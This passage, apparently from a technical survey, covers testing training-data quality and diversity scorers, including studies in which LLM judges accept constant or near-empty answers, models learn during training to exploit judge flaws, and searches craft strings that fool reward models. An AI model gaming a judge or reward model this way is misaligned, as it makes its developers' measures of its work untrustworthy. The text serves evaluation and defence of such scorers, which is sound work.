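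The choice of originals also affects the flip rate. Walsh and Ivan sampled answers evenly across the range of scores, which helps show whether an effect depends on the starting score. But suppose form changes flip 40% of the texts near the threshold and 2% of the rest. A test set with 20% of its texts near the threshold would have a flip rate of 9.6%. If only 5% of ordinary web pages are that close, their flip rate would be 3.9%. The tester has to reweight the results before applying them to the web.

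To compare two scorers, the tester should run both on the same pairs and count the pairs where only one flips. Suppose one scorer flips on 60 of 1,000 pairs and the other on 45, with 30 in common, so the first flips alone on 30 pairs and the second alone on 15. By McNemar's test, which Namjoo and colleagues also use, a split at least this uneven would occur about 4% of the time if the scorers were equally robust. Comparing 6% with 4.5% as if they came from separate samples would give about 13%, and the tester might wrongly conclude there was no evidence of a difference.

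Testing many changes of form produces some false alarms. If 28 changes have no real effect, a tester should still expect one or two to look significant at the usual 5% level.

### What a report should contain

A buyer or another researcher should be able to tell from the report what the tester changed and how much the result can be trusted. It should include:

- the exact version of the scorer, its limit on text length, and the threshold or top fraction used (for a top fraction, testers should keep the cut-off from the original pool, since rewriting every text would move it)
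- where the originals came from and how the tester sampled them
- the instructions and model used for each rewrite, with results for a neutral rewrite as a control
- how the tester checked the content, how many pairs failed, and how many planted changes the checker missed
- flips from rejection to acceptance and from acceptance to rejection, as separate counts with intervals
- how far scores fell when the tester damaged the content, broken down by type of damage
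- the accuracy of a surface-only classifier on the test pairs
- results for each change of form and each domain as well as the average
- for a corpus score, all four corner scores, R and its scale, the graded series, the number of texts and the embedding model.

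## Tests that search for high-scoring bad data

A scorer that rejects all 300 poor texts in a fixed test could still accept about 1% of poor texts overall. At that rate, a supplier who tries 500 drafts has an over 99% chance (1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰) of getting at least one accepted. A supplier who learns from each rejection should need fewer drafts.

A fixed test set also contains only the tricks its makers thought of. In *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks*, Zheng, Pang and colleagues (2024) showed how much such a test set can miss. They studied AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark in which a GPT-4 model compares a chatbot's answers to 805 instructions with those of a reference chatbot. Their "null model" gave the same irrelevant answer to every instruction, so it should have lost every comparison.

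A constant answer laid out to confuse the judge about which text it was grading had a win rate of 76.8% (after a correction for length), and an automatic search raised that to 86.5%. The best verified chatbot on the benchmark had 57.5%. Constant answers that only praised themselves won less than 1% of the time, so a tester who tried only those would have wrongly concluded that the judge was robust.

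With that judge, most of the win rate came from the hand-made answer rather than the search. With Llama-3-8B as the judge, the same answer had a win rate of only 2.9%, and the search raised it to 95.4%. These judges are now old, so the figures are weak evidence about current ones.

### The search loop

A search test replaces the fixed list with an optimiser, which proposes texts, gets their scores, and uses them to decide what to try next. The test has four steps:

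1. The tester fixes a property that makes the data bad by construction. For example, every text must contain no information, or the whole corpus must stay within one domain.
2. The optimiser raises the score without changing that property. It could be a program that swaps words, a language model that revises drafts, or a model trained with the score as its reward.
3. Someone or something other than the scorer checks that the best texts still have the property.
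4. The tester plots the best score among texts that passed the check against the number of texts scored so far.

Over-optimisation experiments with reward models need a separate measure of true quality to show when a rising score no longer reflects better quality. Here the constraint keeps the data's value low throughout, so any large rise in the score is an error.

The plot should include a second curve for the same number of drafts written without feedback, because the best of 1,000 drafts will usually beat the best of ten by luck. The gap between the curves is the improvement due to feedback. A horizontal line at the typical score of good data shows whether the bad data score as high. The tester should repeat the search from several starting points, because a single run can get stuck.

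### Near-empty answers that judges accept

Sometimes an optimiser finds a flaw that nobody was looking for. In *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) were training a language model to solve problems, with Qwen2.5-72B as the judge that determined the reward. The judge compared each answer with a reference solution and accepted or rejected it. Partway through training, the answers shrank to fewer than 30 tokens. The model had learned to write only the kind of phrase that opens a solution, and the judge kept accepting it.

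They then tried ten near-empty answers on a range of judges and five sets of questions. Qwen2.5-72B accepted them 66.8% of the time on average. GPT-4o averaged 14.6%, but in one set it accepted one of the ten answers on 53.6% of the questions. Ordinary validation wouldn't have revealed this, because Qwen2.5-72B agreed closely with human graders on 500 normal answers (Cohen's kappa of 0.88, where 1 is perfect agreement).

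To fix the problem, Zhao and colleagues took 20,000 model-written solutions, kept only the first sentence of each, and labelled these fragments as wrong. They added them to 160,000 ordinary training examples and trained new judges, called Master-RMs. The smaller Master-RM accepted the ten near-empty answers 0.1% of the time, although none of the ten were in its training data.

*AdvJudge-Zero* (Li, Wu and Liu, 2025) searches for strings beyond that list. It builds strings of up to seven tokens from continuations to which the judge model assigns high probability, so they resemble text that a language model might produce. The table gives the share of questions from MATH, a set of school competition problems, on which at least one string fooled the judge.

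| Judge | Ten listed answers | Answers found by search |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B | 82.9% | 100% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 68.0% | 99.9% |
| Omni-Judge | 0.0% | 99.4% |
| General-Verifier | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Master-RM | 0.0% | 9.6% |

The columns aren't directly comparable because the search supplied far more strings (936 for Llama-3.3-70B), which gave it more chances to succeed. The Omni-Judge baseline is also doubtful, which weakens what looks like the clearest case for searching. Zhao and colleagues found that Omni-Judge accepted one of the listed answers on 49.4% of MATH questions, and that General-Verifier accepted one on 66.8%. The prompts for these judges, or the methods for reading their verdicts, may have differed between the two papers.

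Master-RM is a safer example, since both papers report a rate at or near zero for it on the listed answers. The search raised that rate to between 2% and 10% across four question sets, so the repair had worked well but hadn't removed the weakness.

In all these tests, the string was the entire answer. When Li and colleagues instead appended the strings to wrong solutions, Omni-Judge accepted 58.1% on average, most general-purpose judges accepted 23% or less, and Master-RM accepted none. Tests with appended strings matter more to a data buyer, because simple length rules would remove a near-empty document before any classifier scored it.

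### Checking that the finds are really bad

Li and colleagues ran their search directly against Omni-Judge and found 526 strings that the judge accepted. But 491 of them contained the correct answer, so the judge was right to accept them. The other 35 were real failures, and each worked on only one question. If the strings had not been checked for correct answers, 93% of the reported failures would have been false.

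An optimiser that only chases a high score often gets there by writing something good. Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, avoided this by adding a second reward model to the search. They trained a language model to write answers that the target model scored highly and the other model scored poorly. Let R₁ be the target's score, R₂ the other model's score, and T the average score that the target gives to ordinary answers to the same prompt. The language model's reward was

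- R₁ − λR₂ if R₁ is above T, and
- R₁ − C otherwise,

where C is meant to make missing the threshold always worse than meeting it. They tried values of λ from 8 to 12, so a low score from the second model counted for much more than an extra-high score from the target. In a simpler version that weighted the two models equally, the success rate fell from 93% to 16%.

The second model's score can suggest that the target is wrong but can't prove it, so the final check needed other judges. On ordinary answers, disagreement between two reward models had almost no correlation with quality (−0.05). On the answers from the search, where disagreement was much larger, the correlation was −0.70. The table shows how often each judge agreed that the target had given the higher score to the worse of two answers. Human annotators saw 50 pairs for each target.

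| Target reward model | Human annotators | DeepSeek-R1 | Llama 405B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork 27B | 100% | 99% | 99% |
| Llama-Nemotron 70B | 83% | 71% | 24% |
| Nemotron 340B | 79% | 76% | 82% |

Training a model on the target's score alone produced real failures in only 18–24% of pairs, according to the same annotators.

Llama 405B missed most of the failures of Llama-Nemotron, the only target built on a Llama model, but did well on the other two targets. A tester who had used only Llama 405B would have thought Llama-Nemotron much more robust than it was. Related models may make the same mistakes, which would explain this result, but one case can't establish that. The LLM judges also had to give the same verdict with the answers in either order, which lowers their figures somewhat.

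Another problem with a checker inside the loop is that the optimiser is also rewarded for texts that the checker wrongly passes. If that happens with one text in 50, a long search will tend to collect such texts, so it helps to keep a second check out of the loop and apply it only once, to the finished texts, as Bukharin and colleagues did with human readers. They acknowledge that their method also can't find an answer that both reward models wrongly score highly.

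### What the searcher may see, and how many tries it gets

A tester has to decide how much information about the scorer to give the optimiser. If the optimiser has the scorer's weights, it can calculate which changes to a text would raise the score fastest. If it has only the scores, it can still try changes and keep those that raise the score. If it has only accept-or-reject decisions, it can't measure how close a rejected draft came to passing, so it has little information to guide the search until a draft is accepted.

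How much access to the scorer a test should allow depends on what a supplier could see. Anyone can download the FineWeb-Edu classifier, so a test of it should allow full access. A buyer with a private scorer still reveals its decisions by paying for some texts and not others. It makes sense to run the test with the supplier's level of access and again with more, in case the scorer leaks or someone trains a copy of it.

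Keeping the benchmark's instructions and the judge's exact prompt secret did little to protect the judge in Zheng and colleagues' experiments. Their search used a few public instructions instead of the benchmark's own (ten for the GPT-4 judge on AlpacaEval, over 384 steps). With Llama-3-8B as judge, using the real instructions raised the win rate only from 95.4% to 99.8%. A search on paraphrased versions of the judge's prompt still produced an answer with a 92.1% win rate under the official prompt.

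The number of tries matters most when the optimiser sees only decisions. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, trained a small language model on mathematics problems with an LLM judge's verdict as the only reward. A rule-based checker, hidden from the model, recorded which answers were actually correct. Before training, they measured how often the model wrote each of 14 kinds of worthless answer and how often the judge accepted each kind. From these they calculated

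exposure = N × p × a,

where N is the number of answers per training step (256), p is the share of answers of that kind, and a is the judge's acceptance rate. A trick that the model uses 1% of the time and the judge accepts 80% of the time has an exposure of about 2 rewarded answers per step. A trick with a usage of 4% and an acceptance rate of 30% has an exposure of about 3, so the model should exploit it first, although the judge rejects it more often.

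In all 12 main runs where the model began exploiting a trick, it started with the trick that had the highest exposure. That trick had the highest acceptance rate in only six of those runs. A fixed test measures acceptance, so it can identify the judge's worst flaw but miss the one an optimiser will find.

These experiments also show how a search can miss a serious flaw. The original model almost never wrote worthless answers (19 in 174,760), so Lyu and colleagues had to fine-tune it to produce them. Without fine-tuning, the model exploited nothing in 300 training steps, even against a judge with known weaknesses. In the main runs where the model learned a trick, the judge had first accepted 234 to 804 examples of it. The original model's exposure was below 0.03 accepted examples per step, so at that rate it would have needed at least 7,800 steps to reach 234.

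A 2026 judge, Qwen3.6-35B, accepted one worthless answer on 84.7% of problems but almost no other worthless answers. It would have passed a test that left that answer out, or a search that rarely produced it. The run whose model initially used that answer least did not find the flaw.

A flat curve can therefore mean that the scorer is robust or that the optimiser is weak. To tell which, the tester can plant a flaw in a copy of the scorer and see whether the search finds it. Lyu and colleagues did this with a judge that accepted any answer not in the required format, and the model was exploiting the flaw by step 150. They tested only one small model on problems with whole-number answers, so the counts won't carry over to document scorers, but it should still be useful to distinguish how often an optimiser tries a trick from how often the trick works.

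### Whether a find works on other scorers

If bad texts tailored to one scorer also get high scores from another, a supplier can search without limit against a public scorer and then send the results to a buyer whose scorer is private. Limiting the supplier's queries to the buyer's scorer would then give little protection.

Evidence is mixed on whether bad data tailored to one model also gets high scores from another. Li and colleagues tested strings found with a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on a 70-billion-parameter Llama-based reward model that grades answers from 1 to 5. The share of bad answers graded 4 or higher rose from 37.7% to 80.9%. Bukharin and colleagues found that answers tailored to Skywork 27B transferred only weakly, and they found no transfer between the two Nemotron models.

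So a tester has to measure transfer for each pair of scorers. The simplest way is to search for texts against one scorer, then score those texts, unchanged, once with each of the others. The three classifiers in Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz's Wikipedia-style experiment would be a natural starting point. They share an embedding model, so one might expect texts tailored to any of them to score well on all three.

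A scorer that resists transferred texts can still have a flaw of its own. General-Verifier rejected nearly everything in the table above, but it accepted 32% on MATH when Li and colleagues tried a different kind of string, written with its prompt format in mind.

### Repairing the scorer and searching again

The bad data that a search finds can be used to train a better scorer, but only a new search can show whether the repair worked. Bukharin and colleagues added about 1,000 of the examples they found to the training data, trained a new reward model, and searched again. After two rounds, the search no longer succeeded. Chatbots trained with the repaired model kept improving for two to three times as many steps as before. The process took 672 GPU-hours, compared with 224 for standard training. Adding more than about 1,000 examples made the chatbots worse, perhaps because the examples were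 too similar to one another.

Li and colleagues fine-tuned Omni-Judge on strings sorted by how each seemed to work. Its acceptance rate for strings from other model families fell from about 30% to 10%. They then ran a new search, and the fine-tuned judge's acceptance rate with the 3,954 new strings was 12.3%. Training on strings drawn from the same pool without regard to type left the rate at about 32%.

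They also used a repaired Qwen3-30B judge to train a language model. With the original judge, 5 of 10 training runs on MATH and 3 of 10 on GSM8K collapsed into producing worthless answers that the judge accepted. No runs collapsed with the repaired judge. This is better evidence that the repair works than a low acceptance rate on old strings, because the model could find new ones during training.

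### Searching for a narrow corpus that looks broad

No published test seems to search for high-scoring corpora that vary in form but cover a single domain. Ren and colleagues tailored individual records to data selectors, but they did so to get harmful content selected, not to make a narrow collection look broad.

*Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to running such a search against a pretraining filter. In a simulation, a language model repeatedly revised web comments containing false claims, using feedback on whether the pages carrying them had passed the filters behind Dolma 3, an open training corpus. Extra rounds of revision did not significantly raise the pass rate. This is mildly reassuring, but the filters judge whole pages and a comment is usually a small part of one, so the model had little influence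 over whether a page passed, and much less than a supplier who writes entire documents.

Corpus scores can be optimised too. *DRAGON* (2025) trained a diffusion model (a generator that starts from random noise) using the Vendi score of each training batch as the reward, and this raised the score. The model could vary its output in any way, so the higher score may have reflected real variety.

#### A proposed test with the mortgage corpus

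This design is a proposal, and its numbers are illustrative. The tester writes 100 short fact sheets on mortgage refinancing and turns each into ten texts, making a corpus of 1,000. At each step, a language model rewrites one text. It may change the format, tone, length, layout and intended reader, but not the facts. The new version replaces the old one if it raises the corpus's Vendi score and still meets the minimum document score, such as a 3 from the FineWeb-Edu classifier.

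As with matched pairs, a different language model checks each rewrite against its fact sheet, and people read a sample at the end. The check shouldn't use the same embedding model as the Vendi score. If that model wrongly places a mortgage letter far from a mortgage quiz, a checker based on it could reject the letter as off-topic, and the test would lose the texts that expose the flaw.

The tester also needs reference corpora to compare the score with. Corpora of 1,000 texts on 1, 2, 5, 10 and 20 unrelated subjects, each corpus written in a single form, would let the tester express the result as a number of subjects. In the simplified Vendi example from earlier, with a weight of 0.7 on subject, five subjects in one form score 4.3. A mortgage corpus with 22 equally distinct forms scores higher, so it can look as broad as five subjects even though the embedding favours subject over form.

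The search could run for 10,000 rewrites, first with access to the scores and then with only a yes or no for each batch. To check whether the optimiser can find flaws, the tester could plant one in the scorer, such as a hidden bonus for one unusual format. The tester should also recompute the final corpus's Vendi score with a second embedding model. If the score drops back to the level of one or two subjects, the search was mostly exploiting the first model. If it stays high, both models probably give too much weight to form, and switching between them won't protect the buyer.

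## Checking a scorer against the results of training

A search test can show that a scorer accepts bad data, but only data that a tester made bad on purpose. The most direct way to check whether higher scores mean better training data is to train one model on data the scorer ranks high and another on data it ranks low, then compare the models.

*How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* makes this kind of comparison for the FineWeb-Edu classifier. It compares a model trained on web pages graded 4 or 5 with one trained on pages graded 0 or 1, using 12 benchmarks. The table gives the results for four of the benchmarks and the overall average.

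| Benchmark | Trained on pages graded 4–5 | Trained on pages graded 0–1 |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy (school science) | 17.31 | 3.87 |
| SQuAD v2 (reading comprehension) | 34.54 | 23.86 |
| PIQA (everyday physical reasoning) | 5.73 | 6.30 |
| HellaSwag (common sense) | 7.51 | 8.95 |
| Average of all 12 | 11.82 | 8.83 |

The average score follows the classifier's ranking, but the PIQA and HellaSwag scores reverse it. The classifier favours school material, which is what ARC-Easy tests. A developer who tested on only one benchmark could conclude that the classifier is excellent (from ARC-Easy) or that its ranking is backwards (from HellaSwag).

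### What to keep equal

The models need the same architecture, training settings and number of tokens. Otherwise a loose filter could win because it leaves more text to train on. In this study, each model had 1.2 billion parameters and trained on about 21 billion tokens. Repetition matters too. Nait Saada and colleagues kept every filtered set large enough to train on without repetition, whereas the other study repeated texts when a rewriting format produced too few tokens.

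The rest of the training mixture can hide a difference in quality between two sets of texts. The researchers rewrote pages as tutorials and mixed the tutorials half and half with the pages they came from. Tutorials made from high-scoring pages gave an average of 14.30, and those made from low-scoring pages gave 9.63. When the researchers mixed the tutorials from low-scoring pages with high-scoring pages instead, the average rose to 12.99, and the gap shrank from 4.67 points to 1.31. A buyer who adds a supplier's texts to an already strong corpus may therefore see little change even if the texts are poor.

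A model's results also depend on chance, through its random starting weights and the order of its data. Across nine runs of a 1.7-billion-parameter model on high-scoring web pages, the average had a standard deviation of 0.27. The difference between two single runs would then have a standard deviation of about 0.38 (0.27 × √2), so a gap smaller than about 0.75 could easily be chance. That includes the tutorials' lead of 0.53 over DCLM, the strongest web corpus in the study.

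A tester also has to control for subject matter. Much of the FineWeb-Edu filter's benefit comes from changing the mix of topics and formats, so a high-scoring set and a low-scoring one will usually differ in subject. To find out whether the classifier picks the better pages within a subject, the tester has to compare high-scoring and low-scoring pages with the same topic and format.

### Why the tests must go beyond the corpus's own domain

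Suppose a diversity measure ranks a corpus that covers only mortgages, written in ten forms, above a corpus of the same size that covers ten subjects, including mortgages, in one form. A tester trains the same model on each corpus. The model trained on the mortgage corpus answers 70% of mortgage questions correctly and 40% of questions on each of the other nine subjects. The model trained on the ten-subject corpus answers 50% correctly on every subject.

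Averaged over all ten subjects, the first model gets 43% and the second 50%, so the diversity measure ranked them in the wrong order. A mortgage test alone would hide this error, because the first model leads by 20 points there. (These numbers are invented.) The tester should also include subjects that neither corpus covers, because the second model has an obvious advantage on the nine it was trained on.

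A similar effect occurs with real synthetic data. *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025) reports that models trained only on textbook-style synthetic text had notably higher loss on many other kinds of text, especially when the training set was small. Testing only on textbooks would probably have missed this.

For the lender who wants a refinancing assistant, the mortgage test is of course the right one.

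### Do restyled pages deserve their higher scores?

Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz trained no models, so their Wikipedia-style rewrites might really have been better than the originals. *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* provides some evidence on this from training. The researchers rewrote high-scoring web pages in several ways and mixed each set of rewrites half and half with high-scoring pages.

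| Training data | Average over 12 benchmarks |
|---|---|
| High-scoring pages, no rewrites | 11.82 |
| With rewrites that extract knowledge into textbook-like passages | 11.81 |
| With summaries | 13.01 |
| With Wikipedia-style rewrites | 13.14 |
| With condensed paraphrases | 13.17 |
| With continuations of the pages in their own style | 13.73 |

Adding Wikipedia-style rewrites improved the model by 1.32 points, more than half of which came from SQuAD v2 alone. The encyclopedic style doesn't seem to be the reason for the improvement, because condensed paraphrases helped just as much, continuations in each page's own style helped at least as much, and textbook-like passages didn't help at all.

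This is indirect evidence, because all the source pages already had high scores. The most important pages for a filter are those that a rewrite lifts over the threshold. A better test would train one model on the original versions of those pages, a second on the rewritten versions, and a third on pages that passed without rewriting. If the second model did no better than the first, the increase in score would be an error.

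### Data-conditioning

Nait Saada and colleagues propose a training-based check that needs no benchmarks. Take two datasets, D_clean and D_dirty, and train a model on the same number of samples from each. Call the resulting parameters θ_clean and θ_dirty, and let L(θ, D) be the model's loss on D. The first dataset is better data-conditioned than the second if

L(θ_clean, D_dirty) ≤ L(θ_dirty, D_dirty).

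The model trained on the clean set predicts the dirty text at least as well as a model trained on the dirty text. A developer with enough clean data therefore has no reason to train on the dirty data.

With perfect training and plenty of data, the clean set could never win outright, because the model trained on the dirty set would have the lowest possible loss on dirty text. Real training doesn't meet these conditions, and some data are easier to learn from than others, so a clean set can win outright.

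They first tested the idea on data whose quality ranking they knew. They scrambled the tokens in a chosen share of documents from a web crawl, then trained a model on each mixture and tested it on all the others. Models trained on less scrambled mixtures usually predicted the more scrambled ones better than models trained on those mixtures did. The exception was the set with no scrambled documents, probably because a model that has never seen scrambled text is poorly prepared for it.

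Nait Saada and colleagues then divided the crawl into bands by classifier score, with OpenOrca as the reference set. Training on a higher band did not consistently help on the lower ones, as it should have if the score measured quality in this sense. Bands with middling scores were better data-conditioned than both the bottom 30% and the top 5%, so a model trained on middling pages did better on the top 5% than a model trained on the top 5% itself. The researchers suggest that the middling bands may be more diverse.

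A filter can fail this test and still be useful, since these classifiers do improve benchmark results. One experiment used the top 20% of the crawl as a new reference set and filtered again. A model trained on the resulting top 1% reached 53.8% accuracy, compared with 50.1% for one trained on the top 20%.

Small models may be enough for the check. Nait Saada and colleagues repeated the scrambling experiment with models of 125 million to 1.3 billion parameters and fitted a standard formula to the loss for each pair of training and test mixtures:

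L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β,

where N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and the other letters are constants fitted separately for each pair. The pattern of which mixture beat which stayed mostly the same as models grew, although the advantage of cleaner data narrowed with more tokens. They did this only for scrambled text. Subtler differences in quality might not be so stable, and anything above 1.3 billion parameters is an extrapolation from the formula.

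This test is better at rejecting a claim of general quality than at ranking specialised data. A mortgage corpus would almost certainly fail it against ordinary web text, however high its document scores, because a model trained only on mortgage documents will predict recipes and football reports badly. But if the test compared two sound corpora on different subjects, such as chemistry and law, a model trained on each would predict its own subject best, and neither corpus would count as cleaner.

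### Educational scores of synthetic text

In its synthetic-data playbook (2026), Hugging Face describes 90 experiments from the same project as the rewriting results above. In each one, the researchers had a language model rewrite web text in a particular way, trained a model on the result and tested that model on the 12 benchmarks. They also scored the text before and after rewriting with the FineWeb-Edu and *DataComp-LM* classifiers. Seven experiments had faulty scores, leaving 83 for the comparison.

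| Classifier score | Rank correlation with average benchmark result |
|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu, original text | 0.27 |
| FineWeb-Edu, rewritten text | −0.08 |
| *DataComp-LM*, rewritten text | 0.56 |
| *DataComp-LM*, change from original to rewritten | 0.61 |

With 83 experiments, the 95% interval is about −0.29 to 0.14 for the value of −0.08, and about 0.45 to 0.73 for the value of 0.61. The real uncertainty is larger because many experiments shared a prompt, a rewriting model or source pages.

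The FineWeb-Edu classifier gave lower scores to tables, question-and-answer lists and worked maths problems, which were among the formats that produced the best models. Hugging Face calls this a case where the proxy "actively misleads". Regressional Goodhart probably explains part of the drop in scores, because the researchers had chosen many of the source pages for their scores of 4 or 5, and scores that high tend to drop after almost any rewrite.

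*DataComp-LM* scores rose in nearly every experiment, whatever the prompt, but were only loosely related to benchmark results. A supplier could therefore expect almost any clean rewrite to raise the score, whether or not it makes the text better for training. Hugging Face concludes that developers have to test synthetic data by training models on it and evaluating those models.

The same FineWeb-Edu classifier separated good web pages from bad ones fairly well in the comparison at the start of this section. A developer could not have inferred from its success with ordinary pages how it ranks rewritten ones.

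### How well diversity measures predict results

Yang, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Data Diversity for Instruction Tuning*, checked 11 diversity measures against the results of training. They built 53 datasets of 10,000 instruction-answer pairs each, all from the same three sources. Some datasets were selected for variety, some were random, and some deliberately included many duplicates. They fine-tuned Llama-3-8B on each dataset, had GPT-4 grade the resulting chatbots on two benchmarks, and computed the correlation between each measure and the grades.

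Measures based on vocabulary correlated only weakly with performance, because good and bad datasets had similarly varied words. Measures based on distances between embeddings did better, but they scored datasets built with K-Center-Greedy higher than their training results justified. This method keeps adding the example farthest from those already chosen. Yang and colleagues found that every measure gave higher scores to data selected by its own criterion, so Goodhart's law applies even when no supplier is trying to game the scorer.

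Their own measure, NovelSum, reached a correlation of 0.97. It adds up, over all pairs of texts i and j in the dataset,

(1/rank)^α × σ(j)^β × d(i, j).

Here d is the distance between the two embeddings. The rank is 1 if j is i's nearest neighbour, 2 if it is the second nearest, and so on, so close neighbours count most. The density factor σ(j) is 1 divided by the total distance from j to its K nearest neighbours in the whole source pool. It gives distances more weight in crowded regions, on the grounds that similar-looking texts about mathematics or code can still contain different information.

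That correction could help a supplier of mortgage texts. Suppose the mortgage texts are all 0.1 apart, the texts in a broad corpus of the same size are all 0.5 apart, and each text is as far from its ten nearest neighbours in the pool as it is from the rest of its corpus. With K = 10, the density factors are 1/(10 × 0.1) = 1 for the mortgage texts and 1/(10 × 0.5) = 0.2 for the broad corpus. If β is 1, every adjusted distance is 0.1 in both corpora, so they get the same NovelSum. A smaller β would favour the broad corpus, but less than plain distance would. The 53 datasets don't test this, because their instructions came from general collections that weren't written to raise the measure.

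The evidence is also somewhat weaker than 0.97 would imply. The 53 datasets came from repeated runs of a few selection methods, so they aren't 53 independent tests, and datasets made mostly of duplicates are easy to rank at the bottom.

Jung and colleagues ran a larger study of this kind to test G-Vendi, the gradient-based measure, using more than 300 training runs and controlling for data size and quality. G-Vendi had a rank correlation of about 0.9 with performance on unfamiliar benchmarks, both in mathematics and in natural language inference (judging whether one sentence follows from another). Because the benchmarks were unfamiliar, this result is more relevant to breadth than most. But the data consisted of reasoning problems for fine-tuning, so the correlation doesn't apply directly to a corpus of web documents, where G-Vendi may respond to form.

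Variety of form can also be useful. In the rewriting project, models trained on data written by the small model SmolLM2 averaged 16.55 across four formats, compared with 14.49 for Qwen3's data, even though SmolLM2 was worse at following instructions. When both wrote maths problems, 7,619 of 10,000 Qwen3 texts began with the same ten characters. Qwen3's texts had only 40 different openings, compared with 1,897 for SmolLM2's. The researchers think this repetitiveness hurt the models trained on Qwen3's texts.

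Results from the other four model families make that explanation less certain. Falcon 3's data had only 476 different openings and Gemma 3's had 1,857, yet Falcon 3's data gave better results (15.54 against 14.72). SmolLM2 had also been trained specifically to rewrite text, which could account for its lead.

### Cheaper estimates

A developer who only needs to choose among several synthetic datasets may not need to train on all of them. *SynQuE* (2025) introduces methods for ranking synthetic datasets by their expected usefulness for a real task, using a small sample of unlabeled real data. Some of these methods use embeddings to measure how far the synthetic data are from the real sample or how diverse they are. Another, Lens, uses a language model's reasoning about the data.

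The estimates correlated moderately to strongly with real performance on tasks including sentiment analysis, writing database queries and web navigation. No method was best on every task. Lens did particularly well on complicated tasks such as web navigation. Estimates for noisy data such as synthetic images were less reliable.

*SynQuE* is attractive to a buyer who worries about narrow data because it uses a real sample. A thousand mortgage texts should lie far from a sample of general questions, even if they also lie far from one another. This depends on whether the embedding gives enough weight to subject and whether the sample represents what the buyer wants. A supplier who obtained the sample could also imitate it.

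### Limits of training-based checks

Training models to test data is expensive. Hugging Face's 90 experiments took 12.7 years of GPU time, or about 51 GPU-days each. Much of that went into generating text, which a buyer of finished data wouldn't have to do, but few buyers could afford to train a model for every delivery. A more realistic approach is to use the scorer for deliveries and train models occasionally to check the scorer.

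The choice of benchmarks can decide the result. In the rewriting project, maths problems written by a small Gemma model beat DCLM by 1.54 points on average. SQuAD v2 counts for a twelfth of that average, but its 11.25-point gain accounts for 0.94 of the 1.54 points. Text written as questions and answers may partly teach a model the format of such tests, and the researchers distinguish general data quality from "benchmark-format alignment". Nait Saada and colleagues also found that no reference set produced the best filter for every benchmark.

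Leaked test questions can also raise results. The researchers in the rewriting project searched for documents that shared ten consecutive words with a benchmark question. They found 841 per billion tokens in the high-scoring FineWeb-Edu pages and 814 in the low-scoring ones, so leaks of this kind probably don't explain the difference in results between the two. The rewritten texts had 735, but rewriting breaks up exact phrases, so a rewrite could contain the substance of a test question without matching ten words in a row.

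Finally, a scorer that correlates highly with training results on ordinary data can still fail completely on data tailored to raise its scores. Suppose a diversity measure ranks 53 datasets in exactly the order of their training results, for a rank correlation of 1. A supplier then adds one dataset that gets the highest score and produces the worst model. The correlation across all 54 is still 0.89, but a buyer who picks the top-scoring dataset gets the worst one.

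A validation study should therefore also train models on corpora that a search has tailored to the scorer, and report those results separately from the overall correlation. None of the studies behind this section's correlations with diversity measures or classifier scores did this.

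## Making a scorer harder to game

A developer who finds that tailored data fools a scorer can fix the scorer or rely less on any single score. Suppliers will adapt to either change, so a defence should be judged by how well it works once they know about it.

### Counting domains and setting quotas

The mortgage corpus can get a high diversity score because one number reflects both subject and form. A developer can avoid this by labelling each text's domain separately and computing breadth from those labels alone. If p_d is the share of the corpus in domain d, then

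effective number of domains = exp(−Σ p_d ln p_d).

A corpus spread evenly over 20 domains scores 20, and the mortgage corpus scores 1, whatever its forms.

The shares should be measured in tokens, not documents. Suppose a supplier sends 50 mortgage texts of 2,000 tokens each, plus 50 texts of 20 tokens each on each of 19 other subjects. The corpus has 20 effective domains if we count documents, but only about 2.5 if we count tokens. Labelling errors also raise the score slightly. If the classifier puts 5% of a pure mortgage corpus in a second domain, the score is 1.2 instead of 1, so it helps to report the shares as well.

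Labels also let a developer set quotas. *Data Strategies for Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, distinguishes choosing which documents to keep from choosing how much of each domain to sample. With an ordinary filter, the developer chooses only which documents to keep, and the domain shares follow from that. Wettig and colleagues set the shares first and then ran the quality filter separately within each combination of topic and format, so the cut-off differed between combinations.

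To find good shares, they trained 512 very small models on different mixtures and fitted a statistical model that predicts benchmark loss from the mixture. They tuned the shares for MMLU and HellaSwag, so the table separates those two benchmarks from the other seven.

| Filter | All nine benchmarks | The two tuned benchmarks | The other seven |
|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu | 54.2 | 45.2 | 56.8 |
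| FineWeb-Edu with quotas | 56.2 | 48.4 | 58.4 |
| *DataComp-LM* | 55.1 | 46.2 | 57.6 |
| *DataComp-LM* with quotas | 56.1 | 48.5 | 58.3 |

Quotas helped both filters, and most of FineWeb-Edu's gain carried over to the seven benchmarks not used in the tuning. The gain for *DataComp-LM* on those benchmarks was only 0.7 points, which could be due to chance. Wettig and colleagues also warn that the predicted mixtures are sensitive to noise and may not suit larger models.

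A quota limits how much of the corpus one subject can fill, but a single topic within that subject can still fill the whole quota. Suppose a developer keeps 10,000 documents and reserves 3.3% of the places for Finance & Business. A supplier with 1,000 tailored mortgage texts can then take at most 330 places instead of 1,000. But if the texts take all 330, they leave no room in the quota for documents on tax, insurance or accounting. The developer needs finer labels to prevent this. *CuraWeb* (2026), which describes a system for curating web data, uses a two-level set of subjects, and a developer could set quotas at both levels.

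Suppliers can also game the domain labels. When each domain has its own cut-off, a mortgage text that just fails in Finance & Business might pass in a domain with a generous quota and few good pages. A supplier could try to get the text labelled differently by adding a long opening on family history or health. The quota results above don't show how often this would work, because they come from ordinary web pages, whose authors had no reason to want a particular label.

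A tester can use the same matched pairs used for quality scores to count how often a change of form changes the topic label. Labelling each passage separately would limit the effect of a misleading opening to the passages it covers. Wettig and colleagues suggest a related improvement, letting a page have several topics.

*CuraWeb* computes its quality scores and domain labels from one shared representation of the text. This saves computation and makes it easy to see which subjects a filter removes. But rewording that shifts the representation may change both outputs at once, which is a reason to test the two together.

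### Letting training results set the mixture

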